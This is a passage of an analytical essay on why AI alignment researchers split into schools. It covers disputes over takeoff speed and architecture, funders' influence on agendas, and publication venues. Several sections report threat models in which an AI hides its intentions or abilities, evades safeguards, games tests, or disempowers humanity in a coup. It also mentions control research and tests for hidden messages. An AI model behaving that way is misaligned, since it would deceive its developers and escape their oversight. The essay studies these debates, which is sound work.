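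| Hypothesis | What believing it favours |
|---|---|
| The first AGI will behave like a single agent with open-ended goals | Something close to a proof that the system is aligned |
| Capabilities will grow explosively just before or just after AGI | Solving the problem in advance, since there will be little chance to correct course |
| A catastrophic failure would be extremely hard to recognise or anticipate | Something close to a proof, again |
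| Present machine-learning methods will scale to AGI | Safety research on machine-learning systems |
| Building an aligned AI requires a much deeper understanding of intelligence | Foundational research to remove confusion about basic concepts |
| An AI that tries to help its overseer will tend to correct small errors in its own alignment | Building, testing and correcting as problems appear |

A chain of such beliefs can lead to an agenda. Suppose a researcher thinks that training can produce an optimiser with goals of its own, much as natural selection produced people who seek pleasure even when it doesn't help them reproduce. The first AGI could then be a goal-directed agent even if nobody meant to build one. Such an agent would have reasons to hide its intentions and would look for ways around every safeguard, so its makers might get no warning. The researcher therefore wants near-proof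 of alignment beforehand, and works on the theory needed to provide it.

A colleague might accept the same four premises but expect AI to develop as a collection of specialised services that improve gradually, as Eric Drexler proposed. Many failures would then be visible while people could still fix them, so the colleague would work on detecting and correcting faults. Gradual progress would change which research looks most useful, but it wouldn't guarantee safety, because small problems could accumulate while people came to depend on the systems causing them.

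Cottier and Shah describe the links in their diagram as flows of evidence, not logical implications. Two of their hypotheses are also only partly factual. One is whether the first AGI will be an agent. Some researchers decline to answer because they think the concept of agency is too confused, and the diagram allows for this by offering "defer" as well as "yes" and "no". The other is whether alignment needs deep new insights. A researcher can believe that it does while accepting that present methods will scale to AGI, and this belief is partly about what would count as a satisfactory solution.

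Cottier and Shah thought that many researchers still expected explosive growth in some form, but apparently far fewer than a few years earlier. They credited this shift to the writing of Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, but couldn't tell whether people had changed their minds or newcomers had arrived with different views. Only a change of mind would support the idea that researchers choose agendas by weighing evidence.

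### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) is a reply to *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. Christiano agrees with much of the list, so the two share many concepts. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He doubts that developers could write any reward function that an arbitrarily intelligent AI could safely maximise. He also thinks that an AI will learn how the world works more reliably than it will learn to be nice, and that many alignment projects don't address the main difficulties.

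Most of Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreements are about what will happen before such systems are built. Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical attempt, but he thinks researchers can learn useful things beforehand, for example by studying how an AI might behave well in order to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky often imagines AIs that conceal their abilities until they can attack. Christiano replies that developers constantly train systems to do impressive things, and that this training selects strongly against systems that hold back. He also rejects the scenario in which an AI is trained at a low level of intelligence and then released at a much higher one, because developers can keep training it as its intelligence grows.

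Vanessa Kosoy's *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) traces several of their disagreements to one question about takeoff. Christiano expects each advance to add a little capability and to spread through the economy before the next one, while Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps, with most of the benefit going to whoever makes them.

Kosoy, a theorist, shows that smooth progress could still take people by surprise. Christiano had earlier modelled AI progress as growth in proportion to the square of the current level:

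dx/dt = x², so x = 1/(T − t)

The curve has no jumps, but each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the level becomes infinite at time T. Christiano had also argued that a new technology starts out worse than the old one and overtakes it without a sudden jump in performance. Kosoy combines the two ideas by proposing a second curve of the same kind for AI designed specifically to improve itself. Suppose the second curve rises five times as fast at any given level, and overtakes the first when the first is ten years from becoming infinite. The time remaining then drops suddenly from ten years to two, even though performance doesn't jump.

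Whether such a second curve exists is a factual question. Christiano thinks that the ability to improve AI will develop gradually, like other abilities, while Kosoy's theoretical models suggest that it could come early and then dominate further progress. One commenter on her review expects gradual improvement up to AGI followed by a leap to superintelligence within months, for unrelated reasons. Cottier and Shah's diagram allows for this combination because it treats explosive growth before AGI and after it as separate hypotheses.

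Kosoy's beliefs don't fit either side. She thinks present AI lacks several key ingredients of human intelligence, so she expects occasional spurts of progress, but also longer timelines than either Christiano or Yudkowsky does. Partly for that reason, she is more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how training shapes goals. Yudkowsky compares training to human evolution, while Christiano prefers to compare it to animal breeding because developers can deliberately shape what they train. Christiano thinks people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely show both traits across the present range of human behaviour, though breeding might fail to preserve them far outside that range. Kosoy answers that people might learn to game the breeders' tests, and that developers have poor tools for deliberate shaping without a theory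 of deep learning.

Another question is whether AI will be useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Christiano thinks it will, since checking an idea is usually much easier than producing one. Leike's plan to have AIs help align their successors also depends on this. Kosoy suspects that AI may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, because it is easier to write down a precise objective for capabilities and generate training data from it.

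Part of the dispute, which Kosoy calls "the metadebate", is about which arguments should persuade anyone rather than about AI itself. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky mostly reasons from first principles or draws controversial conclusions from uncontroversial evidence. Christiano argues that if the past twenty years supported Yudkowsky's intuitions, those intuitions should let him predict future events better than people who lack them. The two had made at least one bet that tested this, about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kosoy has some sympathy with the complaint but thinks Christiano overlooks an asymmetry. An unknown flaw in a rocket is far more likely to make it explode than to make it unexpectedly efficient, and Kosoy argues that ignorance about AI should likewise increase worry.

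In a comment on the review, Yudkowsky objected to Kosoy grouping him with people who want to solve alignment on paper. He thinks neither theory nor experiments on systems weak enough to be safe will be enough, and that humanity should stop and enhance human intelligence before going on. His position therefore doesn't come from preferring theory to experiment.

### Byrnes and a different kind of AI

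Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%, according to Shapira in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes traces his disagreement with most of the field to one expectation, that language models will never reach superintelligence. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to it.

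Byrnes expects "brain-like AGI" instead, a system that would use the same kinds of learning methods as the human brain. He cites the brain itself as evidence that such methods are possible. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less one uniform learning algorithm, though nobody knows how that algorithm works. It has to be simple enough to fit in a rather small genome, yet people with essentially the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets.

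Byrnes draws several conclusions:

- Training would require very little computing power, perhaps one gaming graphics card. Tens of thousands of groups could do it, so governments could not keep track of them all by watching large data centres.
- Once the new method did anything impressive, developers would need only about 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, puts millions of person-years in the same gap.
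- The change from apparently irrelevant to superintelligent would take two years at most. A single training run might cover the whole distance.
- Developers might never release an intermediate version, so the public would see no early failures.

Researchers should therefore prepare while the new kind of AI still looks irrelevant. Byrnes studies how the brain produces compassion and respect for norms, hoping to learn what developers should write into a future system's reward function. He doubts that the new AIs could help with this work. He thinks that by the time they could do useful alignment research, it would be much easier for them to invent superintelligence.

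The brain shows that some compact learning algorithm can produce human intelligence, but not that engineers could get from a first impressive version to superintelligence in 30 person-years. To support the second claim, Byrnes relies partly on AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch and needed little extra work to go from skilled human play to far better. He also can't think of an obstacle that would hold a new system at an intermediate stage for long. In a note added in July 2026, he says that improvements in language models accumulate slowly largely because the models depend on data and computing power, so this pattern would not carry over to brain-like AGI.

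*Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that a change of architecture would make alignment harder. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text. Byrnes illustrates this with partly invented odds that a model will produce a difficult proof: 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after learning to predict text, and 30% after all later training. Learning to predict text improves the odds by 47 orders of magnitude, and later training improves them by about two and a half more. People who are kind in ordinary text usually aren't plotting anything, so a model that imitates their kindness probably isn't either.

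A brain-like AI would not imitate people this directly. If it saw someone queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but would queue only if it already wanted some. Its wants would come from reinforcement learning, with rewards its developers had programmed. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would make such a system care about people.

If this is the whole disagreement, Byrnes should become much less worried once he assumes that language models will scale. To some extent he does. He says he can make sense of his colleagues' optimism by imagining that Claude gets smarter while its remaining oddities disappear. But he also thinks that a language model could reach AGI only if developers relied much less on imitation and much more on reinforcement learning, which would remove what makes today's models fairly safe. He would therefore remain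 more worried than most of his colleagues, but researchers can test his reason by measuring whether additional reinforcement learning makes models more deceptive.

In a comment on the essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, says that many or most of the techniques he thinks about, such as interpretability, control and training from human feedback, would also work on AGI closer to MuZero, a program that learns and plans by reinforcement. He also expects worse versions of any new system to come before a full AGI, probably with language models as components. Byrnes thinks that training from human feedback works on language models only because it gently selects among behaviours they have already learned from text, and that in a brain-like AI, rewards would have to build the behaviour from nothing. Even if both were certain that AGI would use a new architecture, they would still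 disagree about how much present work would carry over.

Part of their disagreement was over the meaning of "continuous". Byrnes recalled Greenblatt using the word to describe the shift from MuZero to language models, and found this baffling because the two kinds of system pose such different alignment problems. Greenblatt explained that he meant measures such as benchmark scores show no sudden breaks, and that two systems can differ greatly even if progress between them is smooth. This clarification doesn't settle which methods transfer. Researchers could partly answer that question now by trying current methods on agents like MuZero, though Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to differ from those agents too.

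Byrnes also disagrees with Yudkowsky, partly for a factual reason, although both expect disaster without new ideas. Evolution shaped human desires in two steps. It produced innate drives, which then shaped what each person came to want during their life. Byrnes expects programmers to write the AI's innate drives directly, which would remove a step. He also thinks a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as about eventual outcomes. His claim that "goodness of the future" may not be a well-defined scale is philosophical, and no forecast about AI would settle it.

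### How a forecast selects an agenda

Some invented figures show how far a factual disagreement can go. Suppose that a research programme adds the following percentage points to humanity's chance of success:

| | Powerful AI comes soon and resembles present models | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on present models | 10 | 1 |
| Theory | 1 | 8 |

Let p be the probability that powerful AI comes soon and resembles present models. The expected benefits are then:

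experiments = 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p

theory = 1p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 7p

A researcher who sets p at 80% expects 8.2 points from experiments and 2.4 from theory. At 20%, the expected values are 2.8 points for experiments and 6.6 for theory. The two are equal when 1 + 9p = 8 − 7p, which gives p = 7/16, or about 44%. Two researchers who agree on every number in the table will therefore choose opposite agendas if one sets p above 7/16 and the other sets it below.

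Researchers sometimes reason this way. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano supposed that a thorough effort to understand the problem might cut the risk from 10% to 5%. One additional person who achieved a thousandth of that reduction would lower the risk by 1 in 20,000, which he considered worthwhile.

The probability p combines whether powerful AI will come soon with whether it will resemble present models, two questions that people often conflate. Someone might be 80% sure that powerful AI will come soon, but think that if it does, there is only a 25% chance it will resemble present models. Their p is then 20%, so according to the table they would choose theory despite their short timelines.

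In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander warns against assuming that a new kind of AI must be far away. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In a simple form of the rule, if an approach has led for *a* years, the chance that nothing has replaced it after *t* more years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). Transformer language models date from 2017, so *a* is 9. The chance of a replacement reaches 25% after only three years and 50% after nine. For a change as large as the arrival of modern deep learning in 2010, the corresponding times are about five years and 16 years.

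The rule is crude because it bases a forecast on a single past interval, but it does expose a weakness in the table. If a new kind of AI arrived in three years, theorists would have little time to prepare for it, so theory would probably be worth much less than 8 points.

A third researcher accepts the other numbers but thinks untested theory is worth only 1 point, however long the theorists have and whatever form AI takes. Experiments are worth 1 + 9p, which is more than 1 unless p is zero, so no timeline makes theory the better choice. Arguing about when AGI will arrive would not change this researcher's preference, because the disagreement is about what theory can establish without experiments to check it.

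*List of disagreements in AI safety* includes the track record of designing solutions compared with searching for them. To settle this disagreement by looking at history, people would first have to agree on which past cases resemble alignment. Someone who distrusts untested theory will probably choose different cases from someone who trusts it, and this is much closer to a difference in foundations than to a difference in forecasts.

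The example suggests a test of conditional agreement, in which two researchers fill in the table before either gives a probability. If their numbers match, they disagree about the future, and evidence should bring them together. If their numbers differ, the next step is to ask why. The reason may be another factual belief, as when Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about which methods would transfer. The questioning can continue until they reach either a fact both would accept as decisive or a disagreement about what could decide the matter.

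Wentworth would stay with theory even if powerful AI were five years away, so he would rate theory highly in that case too. Yudkowsky would put low numbers in all four boxes, so he recommends neither kind of research. Kosoy would object to putting theory and experiments in separate rows. She thinks experiments are especially valuable when researchers use a sound theory to interpret them, so progress in theory would raise the value of experiments. A better forecast of when AGI will arrive would not remove any of these differences.

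### Questions that nobody can answer in time

A critic might say that some of these cruxes are empirical in name only, and that calling them empirical makes the dispute sound easier to settle than it is. If researchers can learn whether a method works on a superintelligence only after somebody has built one, the result cannot guide their decisions beforehand.

This is too sweeping for most of the five questions. Every passing year provides evidence about timelines. In 2025 Byrnes expected people to find out quite soon whether language models would scale to superintelligence. Researchers can examine how training affects goals in each new generation of models. They can also watch progress towards AGI, though growth beyond AGI may be too fast to study.

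Early failures are harder to use as evidence, because a system that shows none may be safe or may be hiding them. Christiano accepts much of the critic's point. He expects that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force a solution until it is too late. He also thinks people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions.

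People can sometimes answer a question well enough to act before the decisive evidence arrives. Engineers, for example, decide how high to build a dam without waiting for the worst flood in a thousand years. They estimate its size from records of smaller floods, and although they can disagree about the result, they broadly agree on the method. Alignment researchers have less of a common method. *List of disagreements in AI safety* criticizes debates about superintelligence for returning to a handful of examples, such as humans compared with chimpanzees, and often ending in a clash of intuitions.

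Christiano thinks careful argument can make up for some of this. Two mathematicians may have different hunches about a theorem, each formed by years of proving similar ones, but they can settle the matter with a proof because they accept the same rules. He wants Yudkowsky to turn his intuitions into predictions or arguments that others can check. That would help where the two sides accept the same rules of inference, but they may not accept the same rules for reasoning from ignorance, for example, which Kosoy treats asymmetrically, as itself a reason for alarm.

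How much evidence will come too late depends partly on takeoff speed. Christiano expects developers to build a long series of systems, each slightly more capable than the last, which would let them check at every step whether their methods still work. Byrnes thinks one training run could take a system from obscurity to superintelligence, leaving no intermediate systems to test. A slow takeoff would therefore resolve much of Byrnes's disagreement with the field, but not Yudkowsky's disagreement with Christiano, because Yudkowsky doubts tests on weaker systems regardless of takeoff speed.

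## Funders and employers as the source of the schools

Researchers who agreed about every concept and forecast could still end up in different schools. Suppose a group of them leave university, and half take jobs at AI companies while half live on grants. Ten years later the two halves may study different problems, use different methods and cite different colleagues, because each person did the work that somebody would pay for. They would probably also have good reasons for preferring that work, but might have forgotten that they came to those reasons after taking the job or grant.

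### How money could make a school

Funders can influence research before anyone applies for money, because a call for proposals describes the work they want and people with other ideas may not apply. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which argues for more research on how people use AI, gives OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project as examples. Both mainly sought technical work, and the paper argues that calls worded this way discourage studies of people. A funder's record of rejected applications wouldn't show this effect.

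According to *Studying People to Study AI*, a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of people working with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. With $300,000, a funder might get one such study or 300 computational papers. Because of this difference, even a funder with no preference between the two methods could soon fund a large literature in one and almost none in the other.

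Hiring and mentoring then enlarge the difference. For example, two agendas might start with ten mentors each, one with money to train two newcomers per mentor and the other with money for only one. If every newcomer becomes a mentor in the next round, the first group triples each round and the second doubles, so after three rounds they have 270 and 80 members. Nobody has changed their mind, but a person entering the field is now much more likely to meet the larger group and learn its methods. Alignment has many fellowships that train newcomers under established researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* calls them an effective way to train people, but says they reflect the field's narrow range of methods.

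A job also determines which experiments a person can do. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that less than a decade ago a university could afford to train a language model, because it took only a handful of graphics processors. Companies now own the strongest models, and outsiders cannot change how those companies train them. Nobody outside Anthropic could have run the experiment in which Leike's team removed the training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests. Theory requires no model and little equipment, so someone without an employer may choose it for that reason, while someone else with the same opinions joins a company and does experiments.

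Newcomers can't check most of what they hear, so they rely on senior colleagues. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) tried to limit this reliance by asking participants to answer from their own model of the world rather than defer to other people's opinions.

Independent checks could reduce the need for deference, but they seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small enough that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and only one person judged the papers. When researchers seldom repeat each other's work, they have to judge a result partly by who reported it, and they usually know their own colleagues best.

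Nonprofits that depend on donors have another reason to differ, because each has to explain why a donor should support it instead of a similar group. A named agenda helps. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, one author's dataset of 323 events between 2005 and mid-2026, records 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year. Many are groups of one to five people specialising in subjects such as interpretability or monitoring models' written reasoning.

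Companies don't need to attract donors to the routine work of improving their own models' behaviour. Shallow Review's *Methodology* calls this work iterative alignment and describes it as "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". Few people would call it a school, despite its size.

The number of schools also depends on how reviewers group the research. The reviewers say that an agenda may be united by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". They based their 2025 list less on charisma and more on types of solution than the 2024 list. Some of the personal followings that Shimi noticed in 2021 may therefore not appear in a list that uses different criteria.

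### One community, several schools

The best-known study of the field's social life, *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024), argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. These groups had formed around effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future) and the study of threats to humanity's existence. The study examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

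To illustrate how people join the community, they describe an imaginary computer science student who is interested in the ethics of technology. She finds a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows online discussions about AI. She then chooses a career in reducing risks from AI, takes a job building language models and reads the community's research in her spare time. She seeks out like-minded people and then adopts more of their views, so the example involves both selection and influence.

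In Overthink's podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed described a small, well-funded community with money from its own philanthropies and individual technology billionaires, and with think tanks and polling organisations it had set up itself. Recruits tended to have studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and they read the same few books. Her team first looked at the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. Starting from a fund's grants is a good way to find people connected by funding, but it may miss people who work on alignment without such ties.

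The evidence from Ahmed and colleagues therefore helps explain why alignment researchers have so much in common, such as their concern about human extinction. But it makes the schools harder to explain. If one set of forums, books and donors produced a common outlook, something else must have caused members of that community to disagree about agent foundations.

The same difficulty arises with the field's largest philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which supported at least three schools in the same period without turning them into one. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that it gave $5.6 million over two years to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, the home of assistance games, and $30 million to OpenAI in March 2017. It also supported MIRI.

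A funder could still favour one school by giving it more money. The grant to OpenAI was eight times the size of the one to MIRI that year. But it was for general support of the whole company, so the ratio doesn't show how much the funder valued alignment experiments relative to theory. The funder's 2016 decision about MIRI is better evidence because it published its reasons.

### A funder's verdict on agent foundations

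In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000 to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about its research, and explained at length why it was not giving more. It had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, with some preference for those by newer staff. All five were on agent foundations. Four concerned uncertainty about unproved mathematical statements, the problem that logical inductors address, and the fifth concerned how a system could reason reliably about computations like its own.

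Four technical advisers reviewed the papers, with help from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and reviewed its one unpublished result. The advisers and staff then met for a day to discuss what they had read.

They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research the funder might support. They thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce about the same combined output in one to three years. But the outside reviewer of a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, on a system that reasons about its own proofs, found it technically impressive. MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative".

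This judgement limited the size of the school. Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years because of its doubts about agent foundations. The money would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers.

Those doubts were about the work itself and came before the decision about money. They depended partly on a forecast: the advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Someone who expected a slower or different route to powerful AI could have accepted that judgement and still wanted to fund the theorists. Open Philanthropy also had an intuition that safety research works best when it is closely tied to the latest machine learning. That intuition is closer to a standard of evidence than to a forecast.

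The advisers had research interests of their own, however. They were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic. A funder that asks machine-learning researchers to assess a theoretical agenda will get an answer that partly reflects how they think research should be done. Christiano had thought about the subject longest and tended to be the most favourable to MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem and MIRI's possible contribution better than the others.

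In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) responded to the reviewers and published extracts from an account of MIRI's methods that Yudkowsky had written beforehand. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more time for discussion, whether or not its research had made progress, so the negative reviews gave it little reason to change its mind. MIRI and Open Philanthropy interpreted the reviews very differently, which shows that they don't fully agree about what counts as evidence of progress.

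Social considerations counted both for and against the grant. In MIRI's favour, Open Philanthropy cited the two organisations' shared values, particularly those of effective altruism, and the large amount of time senior MIRI staff had spent on the review. It worried about MIRI's undiplomatic style and limited contact with universities. A funder that wants variety can also give a school a reason to remain different. Open Philanthropy thought the field benefited from having some people concentrate on how standard approaches could fail, and that MIRI's unusual reasoning might suit it to that role.

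The terms for further support pointed the other way. Open Philanthropy expected to reassess MIRI after two years, and said it would then probably want at least one of the following:

- a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for agent foundations
- impressive results from MIRI's newer agenda in machine learning
- some new benefit of another kind

MIRI announced its machine-learning agenda in May 2016, before the grant, so the grant's terms can't explain why it started that work. Terms like these could still draw a theoretical group towards experiments.

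Open Philanthropy increased its funding of MIRI despite its doubts. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) repeated the earlier reservations but announced $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. In 2016, MIRI expected to raise $1.6 to $2 million from other donors and planned to spend $1.8 to $2 million. Open Philanthropy could affect how fast MIRI grew, but MIRI could have continued its theoretical work without Open Philanthropy's money.

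### Funders and assumptions in 74 agendas

If funders shape schools, agendas with different funders should tend to make different assumptions. Shallow Review's 2025 catalogue allows a rough test because it lists funders for most of its 74 agendas and gives most of them a "target case", the reviewers' best guess at how optimistic an agenda implicitly is. The scale, devised by the researcher Richard Ngo, runs from average-case through pessimistic to worst-case. An average-case agenda assumes that the problem is relatively easy, while a worst-case agenda is meant to work even if the problem is very hard.

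The table counts the agendas by whether their funders include AI companies, Coefficient Giving (under either name), both or neither. Entries such as "most of the industry" count as companies.

| Funders named | Average-case | Pessimistic | Worst-case | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies, without Coefficient Giving | 13 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 27 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Coefficient Giving, without AI companies | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
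| Neither, or no funder named | 5 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 22 |
| All agendas | 25 | 19 | 18 | 12 | 74 |

The table lists Coefficient Giving as a funder of 25 agendas. Of the 21 with a target case, seven (33%) are average-case, compared with 13 of 22 (59%) for agendas funded by companies without Coefficient Giving. Companies do fund some worst-case work, including debate between AIs (Google) and tests for hidden messages in models' outputs (Anthropic).

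An agenda's research method is also associated with its target case. The catalogue has 25 "black-box" agendas, which study or change a model's behaviour mostly without examining its internal computations. Sixteen of these are average-case, compared with none of the nine theory agendas. Companies fund a lot of black-box work, so their apparent optimism might come from the kind of research they support.

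Separating the black-box agendas from the rest shows that this is largely what happens. Among black-box agendas with a target case, 10 of the 11 that list companies but not Coefficient Giving as funders are average-case, compared with 2 of the 7 that list Coefficient Giving. Among the other agendas, the figures are 3 of 11 and 5 of 14, so company funding isn't associated with more optimistic assumptions outside black-box work.

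Those ten agendas include filtering harmful material out of training data, writing rules for models to follow and blocking dangerous requests. A company that sells access to a language model needs this work whatever its staff believe about superintelligence. Hubinger, for example, works at Anthropic and thinks the hardest part of alignment remains unsolved. Company money may explain why so many people do average-case research, so their numbers aren't enough to show that they think alignment is easy.

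The theory agendas are harder to connect with funders because the table lists none for seven of the nine. That fits the idea that people can do theory without an employer or a large grant, but a blank entry doesn't mean that nobody paid. The table also lists no funder for control, although *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records that Open Philanthropy gave about $25 million between 2021 and 2023 to Redwood Research, the organisation most closely associated with control. Filling in that blank would raise Coefficient Giving's worst-case total from four to five and lower its average-case share from 33% to 32%.

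The overview table cuts off long lists of funders, so each funder may support more agendas than the count shows. The count gives a large programme and a tiny one equal weight, and the table omits how much each funder gave. The reviewers could see who worked on an agenda when they guessed its target case, which may have affected their guesses. A target case isn't always a belief, since control assumes the worst case as a precaution.

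Coefficient Giving also paid for the review. A commenter from AE Studio, a company listed in the catalogue, reported that its entry gave apparently invented titles for three of the company's outputs and cited a critique that didn't seem to exist. One bad entry hardly affects a count of 74, but nobody knows how many others contain similar mistakes.

Grant data don't provide a better test yet. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, while its count of papers on the subject rises from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. But the grant total leaves out the salaries that companies pay, and it is probably too low even for grants, since Shallow Review lists Coefficient Giving as a funder of at least six interpretability agendas. The figures are therefore not strong evidence that a school can grow with little funding.

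### Selection and influence

Even a complete table of funders and beliefs could not show which caused the other. Suppose 100 people apply to a company, half of them optimists about alignment and half pessimists, and it hires 20. If it prefers optimists, it might hire 16 of them and 4 pessimists. If it ignores their opinions, it might hire 10 of each, and 6 of the pessimists might become optimists after a year among their new colleagues. Either way, the company ends up with 16 optimists and 4 pessimists.

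The difference appears only among all 100 applicants. Selection alone leaves 50 optimists among them, while influence raises the number to 56. To detect this, somebody would have to ask every applicant, including the 80 the company rejected, for their views before hiring and again later. Shallow Review describes agendas over a single year, so it doesn't include the earlier views or the rejected applicants.

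The same pattern could have other causes. Researchers may apply to funders who already agree with them. They may also shape a funder's views, as Open Philanthropy's advisers did in 2016. A company's need for a product that behaves well may determine both what it pays for and which assumptions its researchers find useful.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that Open Philanthropy gave Redwood about $20 million in 2021 and 2022, and that Redwood had set out its control agenda by 2023. Because the grants came first, Open Philanthropy is unlikely to have chosen Redwood for already belonging to a school of control. The grants helped fund the people who founded that school, but this doesn't show that Open Philanthropy told them what to think.

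A stronger test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should start out similar, so if their beliefs later differed, the cause would probably be the money or what came with it. Researchers would have to measure beliefs separately from research topics, because people can change what they work on without changing their minds.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 offers another possible comparison, because it ended researchers' funding for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. FTX's Future Fund had announced about $160 million at launch, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces $18.7 million in payments to named AI safety recipients before the money stopped. If the recipients later adopted the views of their next funders, while similar researchers with secure grants kept theirs, that would be good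 evidence of funders' influence.

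## Venue and writing style as the source of the schools

Two researchers with the same beliefs and equally secure incomes can still look to an outsider like members of rival schools if they publish in different places. One writes a post in a week and reads comments the next day, while the other spends months on experiments, waits for reviewers, and cites the papers those reviewers know. After a few years, they have different readers and use different words for the same things.

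Alignment researchers publish mainly in four forms: posts on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, preprints on arXiv (a public server for papers, many not yet peer-reviewed), papers at machine-learning conferences, and reports on company websites. The table describes usual habits, all of which have exceptions.

| | Forum post | arXiv preprint | Conference paper | Company report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
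| Who decides what appears | The author, though the Alignment Forum admits few new members | Moderators, who don't review the findings | Anonymous reviewers | The company |
| Length | Any | Any | Main text of about eight to ten pages | Any, often long |
| Speculation | Welcome | Allowed, usually brief | Risky outside a short discussion | Only what the company will defend in public |
| Experiments | Optional | Usual in machine learning | Expected, unless the paper offers a proof | Mostly tests of the company's own models |
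| Citation | Links, often to other posts | Formal references | Formal references, and reviewers object to gaps | Often the company's own documents |
| Tone | First person, conversational | Impersonal | Impersonal | Official |

These habits suit different kinds of work. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, found that forum posts usually had one author or a team of fewer than five, while some arXiv papers had more than 60. A large experiment needs more people than an argument, which one person can write. Part of the gap also exists because the forum didn't let all its users list several authors until 2019.

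Papers and forum posts also earn different kinds of credit. *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, a forum post about entering theoretical work, says the forum has no equivalent of submitting a paper. A paper that passes review gains some credibility, and its author gets expert comments. Upvotes depend more on popularity and readability, and they count for little outside the field. Wentworth can do without reviewers' approval. He reports in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that he publishes most of his work on the two forums and that a grant application takes him about a day.

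According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards, documents of about 60 pages that accompany new models. A system card has to describe a particular model, so it is poorly suited to presenting a theory of agency.

### Clusters in the literature of 2022

Kirchner and colleagues tried to find the field's subdivisions without choosing them beforehand. They mapped 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, leaving out the blogs, books, newsletters, wikis and transcripts they had also collected. They compiled the arXiv list by hand from existing bibliographies, an alignment newsletter and their own reading.

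A language model called SPECTER turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects got similar lists. Forum posts often lack an abstract, so the researchers used the first two to five paragraphs instead. They then grouped the texts into clusters with an algorithm called k-means, which places a chosen number of centres among the texts, then repeatedly assigns each text to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average position of its texts until the groups stop changing. They chose five clusters and acknowledged that the number was partly subjective. They named the clusters afterwards, partly by looking at who had written the texts.

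| Cluster | Texts | Most prolific author | Usual venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Stuart Armstrong (154) | Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | Stuart Armstrong (54) | Forum |
| Tool alignment: systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt (20) | arXiv |
| Agent alignment: systems that act in an environment | 567 | Sergey Levine (55) | arXiv |
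| AI governance | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) | Forum |

The paper charts the forum's share of each cluster but gives no percentages. It also doesn't explain why its cluster sizes add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the number of posts and papers it counts.

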